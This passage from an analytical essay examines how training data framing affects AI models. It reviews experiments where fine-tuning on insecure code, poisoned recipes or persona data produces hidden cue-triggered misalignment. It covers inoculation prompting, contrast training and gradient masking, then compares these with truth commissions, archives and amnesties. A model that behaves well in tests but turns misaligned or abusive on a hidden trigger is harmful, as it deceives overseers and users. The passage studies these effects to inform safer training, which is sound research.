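| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |

Mixing insecure code with other examples largely hid the problem. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the models did almost as well on the standard test. A topic can also be the cue for misaligned answers. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

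Training on good conversations afterwards looks much more effective, with a rate of only 0.41%, but that figure comes from one cue, chosen by people who knew what the bad data looked like. A developer who doesn't know which documents caused the problem is unlikely to guess the right cue. Dubiński and colleagues also cite an experiment at Anthropic in which safety training on chat-like prompts removed misalignment in chat, but up to 70% of it remained when the model worked as an agent.

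This is relevant to keeping harmful text in pretraining data, where ordinary pages vastly outnumber harmful ones. The racist forum thread has its own recognisable layout and slang. A model trained on it could respond politely in every standard test but abusively in a conversation that looks like the forum. These experiments used fine-tuning, so they show only that this could happen.

### Requesting the bad behaviour during training

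Inoculation prompting generalises the idea behind the teaching frame. Developers request the unwanted behaviour during training but not in ordinary use. Two teams developed the method independently and published it in October 2025.

In a toy experiment for *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally, the model would learn both habits. When every example came with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, but often still in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the reverse happened. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to training examples of insecure code also greatly reduced the emergent misalignment that results from training on them.

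The likely reason is that training changes a model most when the model gave the text a low probability. Suppose a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1% without the instruction and 95% with it. The training loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, is 4.6 without the instruction and 0.05 with it. Because the model can already predict the Spanish almost perfectly when the instruction is present, training puts little pressure on it to answer in Spanish generally.

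Several results support this account. In the insecure code experiment, an instruction of similar length and style that did not mention any flaw gave no protection. In another test, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, and then found that "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. The same approach worked less well with a character called Alice, who writes in capitals.

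In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues took about 24,000 exchanges from a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds, choosing replies that were both persuasive and toxic. They trained a base model on these replies, each preceded by a request for a mean or harassing response. Training with four of the five requests they tried made the model's later replies less abusive than adding a safety instruction only at the time of use. A request for "a very mean and disrespectful response" worked better than a mild one, and the model's replies remained persuasive.

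The requests that were best at producing the bad behaviour before training were generally also best at preventing it afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. But small changes in wording can have effects that are hard to predict. In a test on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

Inoculation prompting also depends on the model being willing and able to do what the instruction requests, which is a problem for some of the material discussed here. In *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026), safety-trained models refused to produce hate speech when instructed to, and inoculation prompting then failed to stop them from learning it.

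### What inoculation leaves behind

Inoculation doesn't remove the behaviour from the model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction and then tried other instructions. With harmless ones, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", the trained model gave misaligned answers that the original model did not.

In a stranger case, researchers mixed 90 questions whose answers fitted Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, models trained on this data said their name was Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same formatting as the 90 examples. The researchers then added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. In seven of ten training runs, the models claimed to be Hitler at most 1% of the time without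 the instruction, but nearly every time with it.

Instructions with the opposite meaning also worked as triggers. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back at a substantial rate, and so did some instructions that shared only a few words with the original. Results varied greatly between runs. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. When a different inoculation instruction was used, only instructions very similar to it worked as triggers.

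Wichers and colleagues found less of this side effect. Two of their six models became more willing to misbehave on request after inoculation, but the model trained on Reddit replies was less abusive than an uninoculated one when asked to be mean.

Training a model on answers it has written itself also helps. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, with an instruction asking for wrong answers. When another model had written the training answers, GPT-4.1 later gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if the instruction was repeated. This fell to 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, and an instruction to give right answers no longer triggered misaligned ones. That may partly explain why Anthropic reports better results from its own training, where models learn from their own answers and inoculation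 reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90%, though the company measured that reduction without the inoculation instruction.

### Teaching the model where the frame ends

In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues attribute these stray triggers to a lack of contrast in the training data. If every example carries the same instruction, the model gets no examples of how to behave without it. Training then leaves unclear how far the instruction's influence should extend, so a similar or opposite instruction may trigger the same behavior.

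Their remedy is to find a few examples that are clearly free of the bad behaviour and give them other instructions, including neutral ones and ones that forbid the behaviour. These safe examples were 5% of the original data, but the researchers repeated them until they made up 25% of the training data. On average, stray instructions then triggered the bad behaviour no more than in models trained only on safe examples. Putting bad examples among the safe ones by mistake quickly weakened the protection, while treating safe examples as bad did little harm.

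The exact inoculation instruction still triggers bad behaviour. The researchers could weaken this effect by also attaching the instruction to some safe examples, so that it no longer reliably predicted bad behaviour.

Riché and colleagues replace the instruction with a small set of extra parameters. They train these parameters to produce the unwanted behaviour, attach them to the model during the main training and then discard them. The simplest version left fewer and weaker stray triggers than inoculation prompting, but it also preserved less of the behaviour the researchers wanted to keep. Versions that preserved more of that behaviour left more triggers.

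A drawback of contrast is that it can make a model more misaligned under the instruction that introduces the bad examples. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested small models by mixing examples of cheating on a task, given under an inoculation instruction, with honest answers to similar tasks under an ordinary instruction. They kept the total number of examples the same. A model trained only on the cheating examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the inoculation instruction, not far above the untrained model's 4.3%. When only a fifth of the examples showed cheating, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under the ordinary instruction, it stayed at about 4.5%.

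Fewer bad examples therefore did more damage, but only under the inoculation instruction. When all the examples show cheating, the model could link the cheating to either the kind of task or the instruction. The honest examples show the same kind of task without cheating, so the model links the cheating to the instruction. Honest examples of a different kind did less to create that link, and adding mathematics problems instead left the rate at 6.0%.

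Clarke and colleagues summarise the idea in a formula for *L*, the share of a trait that appears in ordinary conversation when the cue is present:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p is the number of bad examples and n_c is the number of clean ones. The value q is 0 if the clean examples are unrelated to the bad ones and rises to 1 if they are the same apart from the cue and the trait. The constant a sets how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task, and c sets how strongly it resists linking the trait to the cue. The cue is usually a small part of the prompt, so c is much larger than a.

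If *a* is 50 and *c* is 1,500, the formula gives an *L* of about 3% for 5,000 bad examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%, while adding the same number of unrelated examples leaves it at 3%. A real experiment also used 5,000 bad examples, with answering in German as the trait and a user's name as the cue. Adding 100,000 clean examples raised the rate from 0% to 72%. The researchers chose the values of *a* and *c* to illustrate the pattern, so the experiment's close match with the formula doesn't test the formula. It also doesn't explain why a very large number of bad examples can sometimes teach the trait without any clean ones.

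The two papers' findings are consistent. Contrasting examples teach a model more precisely when to behave badly. This protects people who never use the cue, but it can also strengthen the cue's effect. It also means a developer can't judge a batch of framed harmful text by training a model on that batch alone. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining or full fine-tuning of larger models, so it is unknown whether the effect occurs there.

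### A frame that condemns

All of these frames excuse or request the bad behaviour, rather than condemning it as a critique would. The results therefore apply only partly to the case for keeping harmful content with an explanation of what is wrong with it.

In an inoculated example, the assistant still does the bad thing and raises no objection, so the model will probably learn that the assistant behaves this way under that instruction. In a critique, the author rejects a harmful passage that someone else wrote. A model trained on the whole text learns to produce the objection as well as the passage, so a similar prompt might produce both. Pages that a model has rewritten to remove the harmful wording give the trained model less of it to reproduce.

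But the opposite instructions that revived the Hitler persona suggest that shared words can matter more than meaning, and a critique shares many words with its target. A user might also be able to get the model to produce the harmful passage and stop it before it reaches the objection.

Dubiński and colleagues came closer to testing an explanation. They trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on wrong trivia answers that another model had been instructed to give as a kind of game. When the trained model received the same instruction, 18.4% of its answers to other questions were misaligned. In a second version, the other model reasoned before answering, for example noting that the user wanted an incorrect answer. Training on both the reasoning and the answers reduced the rate to 3.1%.

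When the researchers removed the reasoning and kept the answers that followed it, the rate was 6.3%, so most of the improvement did not require the reasoning to be in the training text. The reasoning also excused the wrong answers instead of criticising them.

Minder and colleagues inserted comments that are more like critiques, and these helped models resist disguised harmful requests. They also inserted comments in an equal amount of harmless text. If Dymkiewicz and colleagues' results apply to pretraining, that was sensible, because a comment that appears only beside harmful text could become a cue for it.

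A direct test would train separate models on the same harmful passages with a request before them, a critique after them, or nothing added. It would then compare how the models behave in ordinary conversation and when a prompt resembles the added request or critique.

### When people remember the correction

People can also remember a correction and still rely on the claim it corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a typical experiment, participants read that someone started a fire deliberately and later read that this was wrong. Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* that people often still use the original claim, for instance when deciding whether anyone should be punished, even when they remember the retraction.

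*A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that correcting a false claim did not entirely remove its influence. The remaining influence was small on average, with a correlation of r = −.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. The p-value of .045 was only just below .05, the usual threshold for treating a result as more than chance.

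The effect varied between corrections, however. They worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's view of the world and came from the source of the original claim. They worked less well when the original source was credible, when people had already encountered the claim several times, or when the correction came after a delay. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, adds that a correction is most effective when it explains in detail why the claim is wrong.

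Wong and colleagues report that placing a false claim beside its correction tends to reduce the claim's influence, probably because readers notice the conflict and update what they believe. Most of the evidence they report contradicts researchers' earlier worry that repeating a claim to correct it would make it more familiar and so more believable. These findings favour quoting a falsehood and answering it directly, as annotated editions do for human readers.

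Some of these findings are encouraging for a model's developer, who can put a correction in the same document as the claim, without delay, and include detailed reasons. Repetition is harder to address, because a popular falsehood may appear on thousands of pages and the developer's classifier will miss some of them. But people have usually believed a claim before they read its retraction, whereas a model can receive both at once. The human studies also measure what people infer from a false claim, while the experiments on insecure code measure how models behave.

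The closest comparison is *Did he or didn't he?*, which tested false accusations like the one of fraud against Dorian in the forum posts. In each of its three experiments, a single piece of negative misinformation strongly damaged participants' impression of a person. One experiment found a small effect that lasted after a retraction, the other two found none, and the combined results were inconclusive.

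People who read the accusation together with a clear retraction may therefore judge Dorian fairly. A developer could test whether a model would do the same by training it on both texts and then asking about him. The test would need both plain questions and prompts written in the style of the forum where the accusation first appeared.

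## Truth commissions and agreements to forget

A clear retraction may repair the reputation of someone like Dorian, who did nothing wrong. But after a dictatorship or a civil war, the accusations are often true and many people already know it. Some countries have responded with public inquiries, and others have agreed not to revisit the past. Their reasons are relevant to whether a model should keep harmful content with an explanation, though a society remembers in ways a model doesn't.

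### South Africa's commission

A truth commission is a temporary official body that investigates a pattern of past abuses. The National Academies list truth commissions among the ways a state can confront past crimes, along with trials, purges of former officials and compensation for victims. The best known, South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, began work in 1996, two years after the end of apartheid. Under apartheid, a white minority ruled the country and denied basic rights to the black majority.

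The commission took statements from about 21,000 people and heard roughly a tenth of them in public, often on television and radio. A separate committee could grant perpetrators amnesty for politically motivated crimes if they disclosed everything relevant, but they did not have to apologise. Anyone who stayed silent or lied could still face trial. In 1998 the commission published its findings and recommendations in a five-volume report.

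The offer of amnesty gave perpetrators a reason to reveal facts that nobody else could supply, such as where they had buried someone. In return, victims' families gave up the chance to see those people in court. Several families, including that of the murdered activist Steve Biko, challenged the arrangement before the Constitutional Court and lost. Prosecutors later pursued very few of the people who had not received amnesty, so the threat of prosecution turned out to be weak.

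The record also had gaps. During the hearings, Monthly Review's *Between Nuremburg and Amnesia* (1997) objected that the political bargain behind the commission left out who owned what in South Africa. A commission can produce an accurate history of torture and murder and still say little about land and wages.

### Knowing and acknowledging

Govier (1999), in *What is acknowledgement and why is it important?*, discusses a puzzle that the writer Lawrence Weschler reported from a conference about new democracies. Everyone in these countries already knew who the torturers were, and the torturers knew that everyone knew, so it was unclear why a fragile government would risk so much to have it said officially. The philosopher Thomas Nagel suggested that acknowledgement differs from knowledge, and that it happens when knowledge becomes officially sanctioned and "part of the public cognitive scene".

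According to Govier, people acknowledge something when they spell out what they know, usually to others, and accept it as their own. In one of her examples, a mother who has been shouting at her children admits to them that she has been bad-tempered. The children already knew this, but they learn that she doesn't put all the blame on them and that she means to change.

Acknowledgement therefore depends on who gives it. A newspaper can prove that the police tortured a prisoner, but it can't accept responsibility for what they did. By this standard, South Africa's amnesty procedure mainly produced knowledge rather than acknowledgement, since applicants had to disclose what they had done but didn't have to call it wrong. Most of the acknowledgement came from the commission, acting for the new state.

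### The case for remembering

The argument for holding a commission goes roughly as follows:

1. When a state denies or ignores its abuses, it wrongs the victims again, and public acknowledgement helps to put this right.
2. Without a shared record, perpetrators and their supporters can go on denying what happened.
3. A society that has recorded and acknowledged its abuses is less likely to repeat them.
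4. These benefits are worth the costs of reopening the past.

The first premise is moral. A victim can be owed an admission of what was done to them, even if hearing it is painful and doesn't make them feel better afterwards. Archbishop Desmond Tutu, who chaired the South African commission, illustrated this with Ariel Dorfman's play *Death and the Maiden*, in which a woman ties up the man who tortured her. When he admits what he did, Tutu wrote, her experience "is confirmed as real and not illusory".

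Critics reply that public hearings can use victims' pain for the nation's purposes. Susie Linfield concedes in Boston Review that black suffering may have become a spectacle in South Africa. But she points out that torture isolates its victims and teaches them silence, which is a reason to let victims who want to speak do so in public.

The second premise is plausible, but a shared record can also be partial. Forgione and Mahadinah, writing for the International Committee of the Red Cross in 2026, argue that public memory helps protect the facts from denial. They also warn that state-run memorials can leave out some communities or turn memory against them. The third premise is a causal claim that researchers have tried to test.

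### The case for forgetting

The oldest famous agreement to forget comes from Athens. In 404 BCE, after the city lost a long war with Sparta, a group called the Thirty took power with Spartan support and killed perhaps 1,500 people. Democrats overthrew them the next year. The Athenians then swore not to recall past wrongs, which protected most of those who had helped the Thirty. The amnesty excluded the Thirty and a few other officials, unless they submitted to a public examination of their conduct. According to a treatise from Aristotle's school, when one of the returning democrats broke the oath, the council had him executed without trial.

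The Athenians gave up the right to prosecute people over most old grievances, but they did not literally forget. Speakers in their courts went on denouncing the Thirty for years.

Spain made a similar choice after Francisco Franco died in 1975. He had ruled since winning a civil war in 1939. In 1977 parliament passed an amnesty that covered both the regime's political opponents and officials who had violated people's rights. Left-wing parties whose members had spent years in Franco's prisons voted for it. *Behind Bars and Bargains* (Dancy, Marchesi and colleagues, 2019) cites Spain as a country with a single, enduring blanket amnesty.

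They also explain the reasoning behind such bargains, which they attribute to political realists. Former rulers and their supporters often keep enough power to wreck a new democracy, and they have less reason to do so if they don't expect punishment. The danger was real in Spain, where officers attempted a coup in 1981.

The journalist David Rieff argues more broadly in *In Praise of Forgetting* (2016) that remembering is not always a duty, because collective memory is often closer to myth than to history and can feed revenge. Rieff reported on the war in Bosnia, where politicians used centuries-old defeats to justify new violence. In Belgrade, an aide to a Serbian politician handed him a piece of paper with only the date 1453 on it, the year Constantinople fell to the Ottomans. Rieff accepts that forgetting can be unjust to victims, but thinks that peace sometimes matters more.

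Defenders of remembering can answer that the same wars support the opposite conclusion. Govier cites Michael Ignatieff's claim that the Balkan wars of the 1990s would not have happened if Croatia's president had apologised to Serbs for the crimes of Croatian fascists in the Second World War. This claim is very strong and impossible to test, but it points to a weakness in Rieff's argument. Politicians could exploit the memory of those crimes partly because nobody in authority on the Croatian side had acknowledged them.

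Another objection is that the people who suffer from a silence kept for the sake of peace are seldom the ones who gain most from it. Franco's government had honoured its own dead for decades, while tens of thousands of its victims lay in unmarked graves. In 2007 Spain's parliament passed a law that formally recognised victims and helped families search for remains. A second law, in 2022, made the state responsible for the search and annulled the political sentences of Franco's courts, but the 1977 amnesty remains in force.

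Those who favour forgetting can reply that these laws came when Spanish democracy was secure, and might have been dangerous in 1977. This is a good argument for delay but a weaker one for permanent silence, because witnesses die and victims' children may then never learn where their parents are buried.

### Ceremonies in Sierra Leone

In a draft of their study of Sierra Leone, Cilliers, Dube and Siddiqi (2015) explain why telling the truth might heal a community without healing the individuals in it, although supporters of truth commissions often assume it does both. A woman may forgive the man who killed her brother, yet remember the killing more sharply after describing it. People may also think better of their village because it has collectively admitted what happened, even if they chose not to testify.

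Sierra Leone's civil war, from 1991 to 2002, killed more than 50,000 people, and much of the violence was between neighbours. The national truth commission reached few people in the countryside, so a local organisation called Fambul Tok ("family talk") began holding its own ceremonies. According to J-PAL's *Community Reconciliation in Sierra Leone*, each ceremony followed months of preparation. Over two days, around a bonfire, victims described what they had suffered and perpetrators asked for forgiveness. Nobody who took part faced prosecution or received payment.

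The researchers published their results in *Science* in 2016 and a fuller account in a report, *Can the wounds of war be healed?* (Cilliers, Dube and Siddiqi, 2018). They paired 100 sections, each a group of about ten villages, so that both sections in a pair had similar wartime violence, economic activity and mental health. They then randomly chose one section in each pair to receive the programme. They registered their analysis plan in advance and surveyed about 2,200 people, regardless of whether they had testified.

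| Outcome | Without the programme | With the programme (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Forgiveness of perpetrators (−18 to 18) | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Trust in former fighters (1 to 4) | 1.88 | 2.05 |
| Times others named the person as a good friend | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Member of a parent–teacher association | 13.7% | 17.1% |
| Signs of post-traumatic stress disorder | 8.0% | 10.9% |

On a shorter version of the scale, the gain in forgiveness offset about 30% of the difference associated with having had a relative killed in the war. General trust in the community did not change, so the improvement was mainly in how people treated former fighters and how much they relied on one another.

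Anxiety and depression also worsened, and a combined measure of psychological well-being fell by about 0.14 standard deviations. The average change was small, but the programme left about three more people in every hundred with signs of post-traumatic stress. In the 40 sections that the researchers surveyed twice, the harm was as large after 31 months as after nine. Most of the social benefits also lasted.

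The results give little evidence that such ceremonies prevent violence. Attitudes to a future war did not change significantly overall, though slightly fewer people in the programme's villages thought that others would stay out of another rebellion. Reported conflicts between villages roughly doubled, but this was one of many outcomes the researchers examined, and their overall measure of conflict and crime showed no clear change.

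The experiment tested the whole programme, which also set up women's groups and sometimes communal farms. The main results held when the researchers accounted for the farms. The comparison villages had not held a ceremony, but they had not agreed to forget anything either. Casey and Glennerster (2016), in *Reconciliation in Sierra Leone*, add that the war was not fought along ethnic lines, so the findings may not apply to a country like Rwanda. They were impressed that a ceremony costing about $200 could strengthen social ties, but called the psychological harm a "cause for alarm". Cilliers and colleagues suggest adding continuing counselling, but the country had only one psychiatrist when the war ended.

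### Who bears the cost of testimony

Other studies have had similar findings, though most are weaker. *The impacts of peace and conflict resolution interventions on mental health* (García Durán, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies and found that truth-telling was generally associated with more distress. It rated only the Sierra Leone experiment at low risk of bias. In South Africa, a national survey of 4,351 people linked taking part in the commission's work with more distress and anger. A study of 134 people found no significant difference between those who testified publicly, those who gave a private statement and those who did neither. Neither study can separate the effect of testifying from the effect of the terrible experiences people testified about.

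In one study of Rwanda's community courts, survivors who attended without testifying averaged 33.7 on a scale of post-traumatic symptoms, compared with 45.5 for those who testified. Those who only attended also had fewer symptoms than survivors who stayed away. People chose whether to attend and speak, so testifying may not have caused the difference.

Reactions vary even among people who come forward. *The truth project paper one* surveyed 66 survivors of child sexual abuse who had told their stories to a British inquiry. About 39% said taking part had left them feeling traumatised to some degree or most of the time, while 36% said they had felt this way only a little or not at all. Some thought reliving the abuse had been part of recovering from it.

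### Do commissions prevent abuse?

Research across countries has produced mixed results. *Does Transitional Justice Work?* (Olsen, Payne and Reiter, 2009) examined 91 transitions from authoritarian rule. Countries that relied on a truth commission alone ended up with worse scores for human rights and democracy. Countries that used both trials and amnesties did better, with or without a commission. A government may choose a commission alone because it is too weak to prosecute anyone, and that weakness, rather than the commission, could explain the worse scores.

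A later study, *Truth commissions and the prevention of targeted mass killings* (Whigham, Billing and Nyseth Nzitatira, 2024), is more favourable to commissions. It compared changes in 27 countries between 1972 and 2018 and found that mass killings recurred less often in countries that had held a commission. The two studies measured different outcomes, so a commission could help prevent massacres without improving ordinary policing or elections.

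Whigham and colleagues also found that issuing a final report made no apparent difference. If that is right, the hearings, or the political settlement that made them possible, may do more to prevent killing than the published record. Commissions that did not recommend punishment were more likely to be followed by a reduction, which fits the realists' concern about provoking people who still have power.

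The main difficulty in all this research is separating a commission's effects from the conditions that allowed it. The Auschwitz Institute (2020) found that countries with truth commissions scored 2.93 points higher on a 21-point democracy scale than those without, and that countries whose commissions it considered legitimate scored 5.22 points higher. But democratic governments are also more likely to set up legitimate commissions.

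Evidence on amnesties gives mixed support for forgetting. Dancy and colleagues linked amnesties to better civil and political rights, and prosecutions to less torture and unlawful killing. *Accountability for Atrocities* (Esala and Peters, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of whether wars resume. Amnesties granted after a conflict were associated with a lower risk of renewed war only if they excluded serious crimes. In one of the studies, truth-seeking predicted a peace agreement only when combined with reconciliation. The better-supported policies therefore combine some accountability with some restraint, as the Athenians did when they excluded the Thirty from their amnesty.

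### A model as a keeper of memory

A model trained on the South African commission's report could describe much of what the commission found and add, correctly, that torture under apartheid was a grave wrong. But no perpetrator or government would be accepting responsibility through that answer. A training document that explains the harm is a kind of record, and a better explanation would not make it an acknowledgement.

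However, developers can acknowledge their own wrongs. When ChatGPT falsely described Arve Hjalmar Holmen as a murderer, OpenAI was in a position to admit the error to him publicly. Correcting the model's answer would be a separate step, and he could reasonably want both.

As a record, a model is harder to trace to its sources than a commission's report. Makhortykh, Zucker and colleagues (2023), in *Shall androids dream of genocides?*, observe that a search engine returns sources a reader can trace, whereas generative AI writes a new account. They worry that this makes atrocities easier to distort, especially where training data is scarce. Chatbots that search the web can now cite pages, which helps, but a survivor still can't tell whose testimony lies behind an answer drawn from the model's parameters alone.

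A commission also has a recognised right to speak on the matter, and its members hear from victims who can contradict them. Another model may write the explanation that accompanies a harmful training document. One did so for the Duluth postcard, and nobody connected to the dead men had any part in it. Forgione and Mahadinah argue that AI can help people search scattered archives and spare them some exposure to distressing material, but that it can't replace listening to survivors. They give the example of software that reconstructs a missing person's face, producing an image that may shock the family and be wrong. Developers could ask survivors to review the explanations used in training. Their review would make the explanations more accurate and fairer, though it would not give a company the authority of a state.

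The risk of psychological harm applies in part to chatbots. In Sierra Leone, the people harmed had lived through the war, and a chatbot's users may include people like them. A developer could have the model leave graphic detail out of its answer to a general question about a massacre and provide it on request. The studies of public testimony don't show how much difference this would make, because reading an answer in private is much milder than facing an attacker across a bonfire.

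Developers can learn almost nothing about training from the cross-national research on prevention. Any effect of a truth commission probably comes from changes in politics and in what people expect of one another, so the research can't show whether adding context to harmful text makes a model less likely to reproduce it.

Agreements to forget are closer to suppression than to unlearning. The Athenians knew who had served the Thirty and swore not to use that knowledge in court. Refusal training also leaves the knowledge in place, but the Athenian agreement lasted because citizens had consented to it and were willing to enforce it. Someone who downloads a model has made no such agreement and can train the refusals away.

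Rieff's warning applies most directly to what a model does with accounts of an atrocity. If a user asked for a speech that turns an old massacre into a call for revenge, a model could decline and still tell a student what happened. The danger he describes is therefore a reason to curb a model's tendency to write such speeches rather than to remove its knowledge of the massacre.

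## Preserving a record without putting it on display

A society can keep the evidence of a massacre without showing every photograph to anyone who asks. Archivists decide separately whether to keep a record and who may see it, and some researchers want to give AI developers the same choice. They train a model on sensitive material but store what it learns from that material in a part of the model that the developer can lock or remove.

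The International Council on Archives' *Principles of Access to Archives* (2012) define access as the "availability of records for consultation". Access depends on legal permission and on finding aids such as catalogues. Delisting limits only the finding aids. The *Principles* call for any necessary restrictions to be clear and to have a definite scope and duration. Archives should also disclose that closed records exist, so that people can challenge the closure. AI developers seldom describe what they filter out in that much detail.

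The duty to preserve records of atrocities is stronger than the duty to display them. Orentlicher (2005), in *Updated Set of principles for the protection and promotion of human rights*, advised the UN Commission on Human Rights that states must preserve archives of abuses, partly to guard against denial, and penalise anyone who destroys, hides or falsifies them. Victims and their relatives should have access so that they can claim their rights, and accused people so that they can defend themselves. Historians should also have access, within reasonable limits that protect people's privacy and safety, but officials may not use formal requirements for censorship.

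### The Stasi files

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, left more than 100 kilometres of files. When the regime collapsed in late 1989, Stasi officers began shredding them, and citizens occupied the agency's offices to stop them. Some politicians then wanted to close or destroy the files, partly because they feared revenge against informers. A 1991 law instead preserved the files and set out who could see what.

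Anyone may ask to read their own Stasi file. Archive staff black out private details about other people the Stasi spied on, but readers can learn the real names of the informers who reported on them. Vera Lengsfeld, a former dissident, found out that her husband had been one of the people informing on her. Researchers and journalists can use the files under tighter restrictions. Helmut Kohl, the former chancellor, went to court and won significant limits on the release of files about him.

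Many of the files contain gossip and mistakes. If someone disputes an entry, the archive must record the dispute on a separate sheet and keep it with the file. Orentlicher's principles similarly require an archive to produce the challenge with the document whenever anyone requests the document. The original German law would also have allowed people to have information about themselves in the files made anonymous, but parliament repealed that provision in 2002, before it took effect.

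### An annotated *Mein Kampf*

The state of Bavaria held the copyright to Hitler's *Mein Kampf* and used it to prevent new German editions until the copyright expired at the end of 2015. In January 2016 the Institute for Contemporary History in Munich published an edition of nearly 2,000 pages with about 3,500 notes. The notes correct false claims, trace the sources of Hitler's ideas, and describe how his government later carried them out. They are printed around his text, so readers can hardly miss them.

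The edition sold about 85,000 copies in its first year, far more than the institute had expected. The institute concluded that the buyers were mainly people interested in history and politics, and that fears the edition would boost the far right had proved unfounded. This was the publisher's own assessment, and sales figures can't show how anyone read the book. Charlotte Knobloch, a Holocaust survivor who led Munich's Jewish community, had opposed any new edition, while the Central Council of Jews in Germany accepted an annotated one as useful for education.

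People could already find the text without notes online, so the edition only added a better version. A developer whose web crawl contains many plain copies of the book is in the same position. In print, though, the notes stay next to the passages they answer, while a model trained on the edition could reproduce Hitler's sentences without them.

### Deleted evidence from Syria

During the Syrian war, witnesses and activists uploaded huge numbers of videos of bombings, chemical attacks and killings, many of them to YouTube. In 2017 YouTube began using new software to detect extremist videos and removed much of this footage along with the propaganda. It restored some videos after complaints. The Syrian Archive, a group founded to preserve such material, makes its own copies and records where each one came from.

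The lost videos could have served as evidence. Also in 2017, the International Criminal Court relied partly on videos of killings posted on social media when it issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander. Human Rights Watch reported in 2020 that about 11% of the online posts it had cited as evidence since 2007 were no longer available.

YouTube had good reason not to show an execution to a teenager looking for music. It could have hidden the video from the public and kept it for investigators, but investigators had no reliable way to obtain the videos it removed. YouTube's software also had a harder version of the problem that Mendu and colleagues' classifier had with news stories. A fighter may post footage of a killing to celebrate it, and a human rights group may post the same footage to expose it, so the software can't distinguish the two posts by the footage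 alone.

### Images that almost nobody may keep

Keeping a photograph of child sexual abuse is itself harmful, because everyone who looks at it violates the child again. Many countries make possession a crime and give researchers no general exemption. Police and a few authorised organisations hold copies to identify victims and prosecute offenders. For everyone else, the rule is to report the images and destroy them.

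These organisations compute a short code, called a hash, from each known image and circulate a list of the codes, so that companies can check uploads for the images without holding copies of them. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory used this technique on LAION-5B, a public list of links to more than 5 billion images that developers had used to train image generators. He identified more than 1,000 confirmed images of abuse. The list's maintainers withdrew it and, the following year, published a cleaned version.

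A hash can be used to recognise an image of child sexual abuse but is almost useless for reproducing it. However, hashes work only for images that someone has already found. Software that detects new ones has to learn from real examples, which few organisations may lawfully hold. Keeping these images with an explanation is not a serious option, because the explanation would not help the child in the picture.

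### Steering knowledge into removable parameters

A developer who filters out the pathogen text has no version of the model to offer a vaccine laboratory. Suppressing the knowledge instead leaves it in every copy. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested a method between these two, called selective gradient masking. A gradient is the set of adjustments that training would make to the parameters after a prediction, and masking it means blocking some of them. The method works as follows:

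1. The developer reserves a small part of each layer for the sensitive subject. In the main experiments, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 other units.
2. A classifier sorts the training text into sensitive, harmless and uncertain.
3. On sensitive text, the model uses all its parameters to make a prediction, but training adjusts only the reserved ones.
4. On text labelled harmless, the developer switches the reserved parameters off, so that the rest of the model learns to manage without them.
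5. On uncertain text, training proceeds as usual.
6. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

Most of the harmless text can go into the uncertain group. In the Wikipedia experiment described below, only a tenth of that text was labeled harmless.

The main advantage of gradient masking is that it limits what the rest of the model learns from sensitive text the classifier misses. When a filter misses a document, the whole model learns from it. With gradient masking, the reserved part has already specialised in the subject, so missed documents tend to adjust that part more than the rest. Shilov and colleagues call this absorption. They tested it on a model with 64 million parameters trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish standing in for harmful knowledge. When they left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens, the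 finished model learned as much Spanish from it as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of that amount. The leakage also shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

For a more realistic test, they trained a model with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They compared the method with a weak filter, which removed articles labelled as biology, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows what share of its full training an ordinary model would need to do equally well on each subject. A low figure means the model does poorly on that subject, which is the aim only for biology.

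| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | Gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 93% | 33% | 62% |
| General knowledge | 110% | 115% | 95% |

Gradient masking removed slightly more biology than the strict filter and kept much more of the related knowledge. But it kept much less than the weak filter, which already removed most of the biology. The filtered models did better than the ordinary one on general knowledge because they were trained on more general text in place of what the filters removed. Gradient masking instead made training about 5% less efficient.

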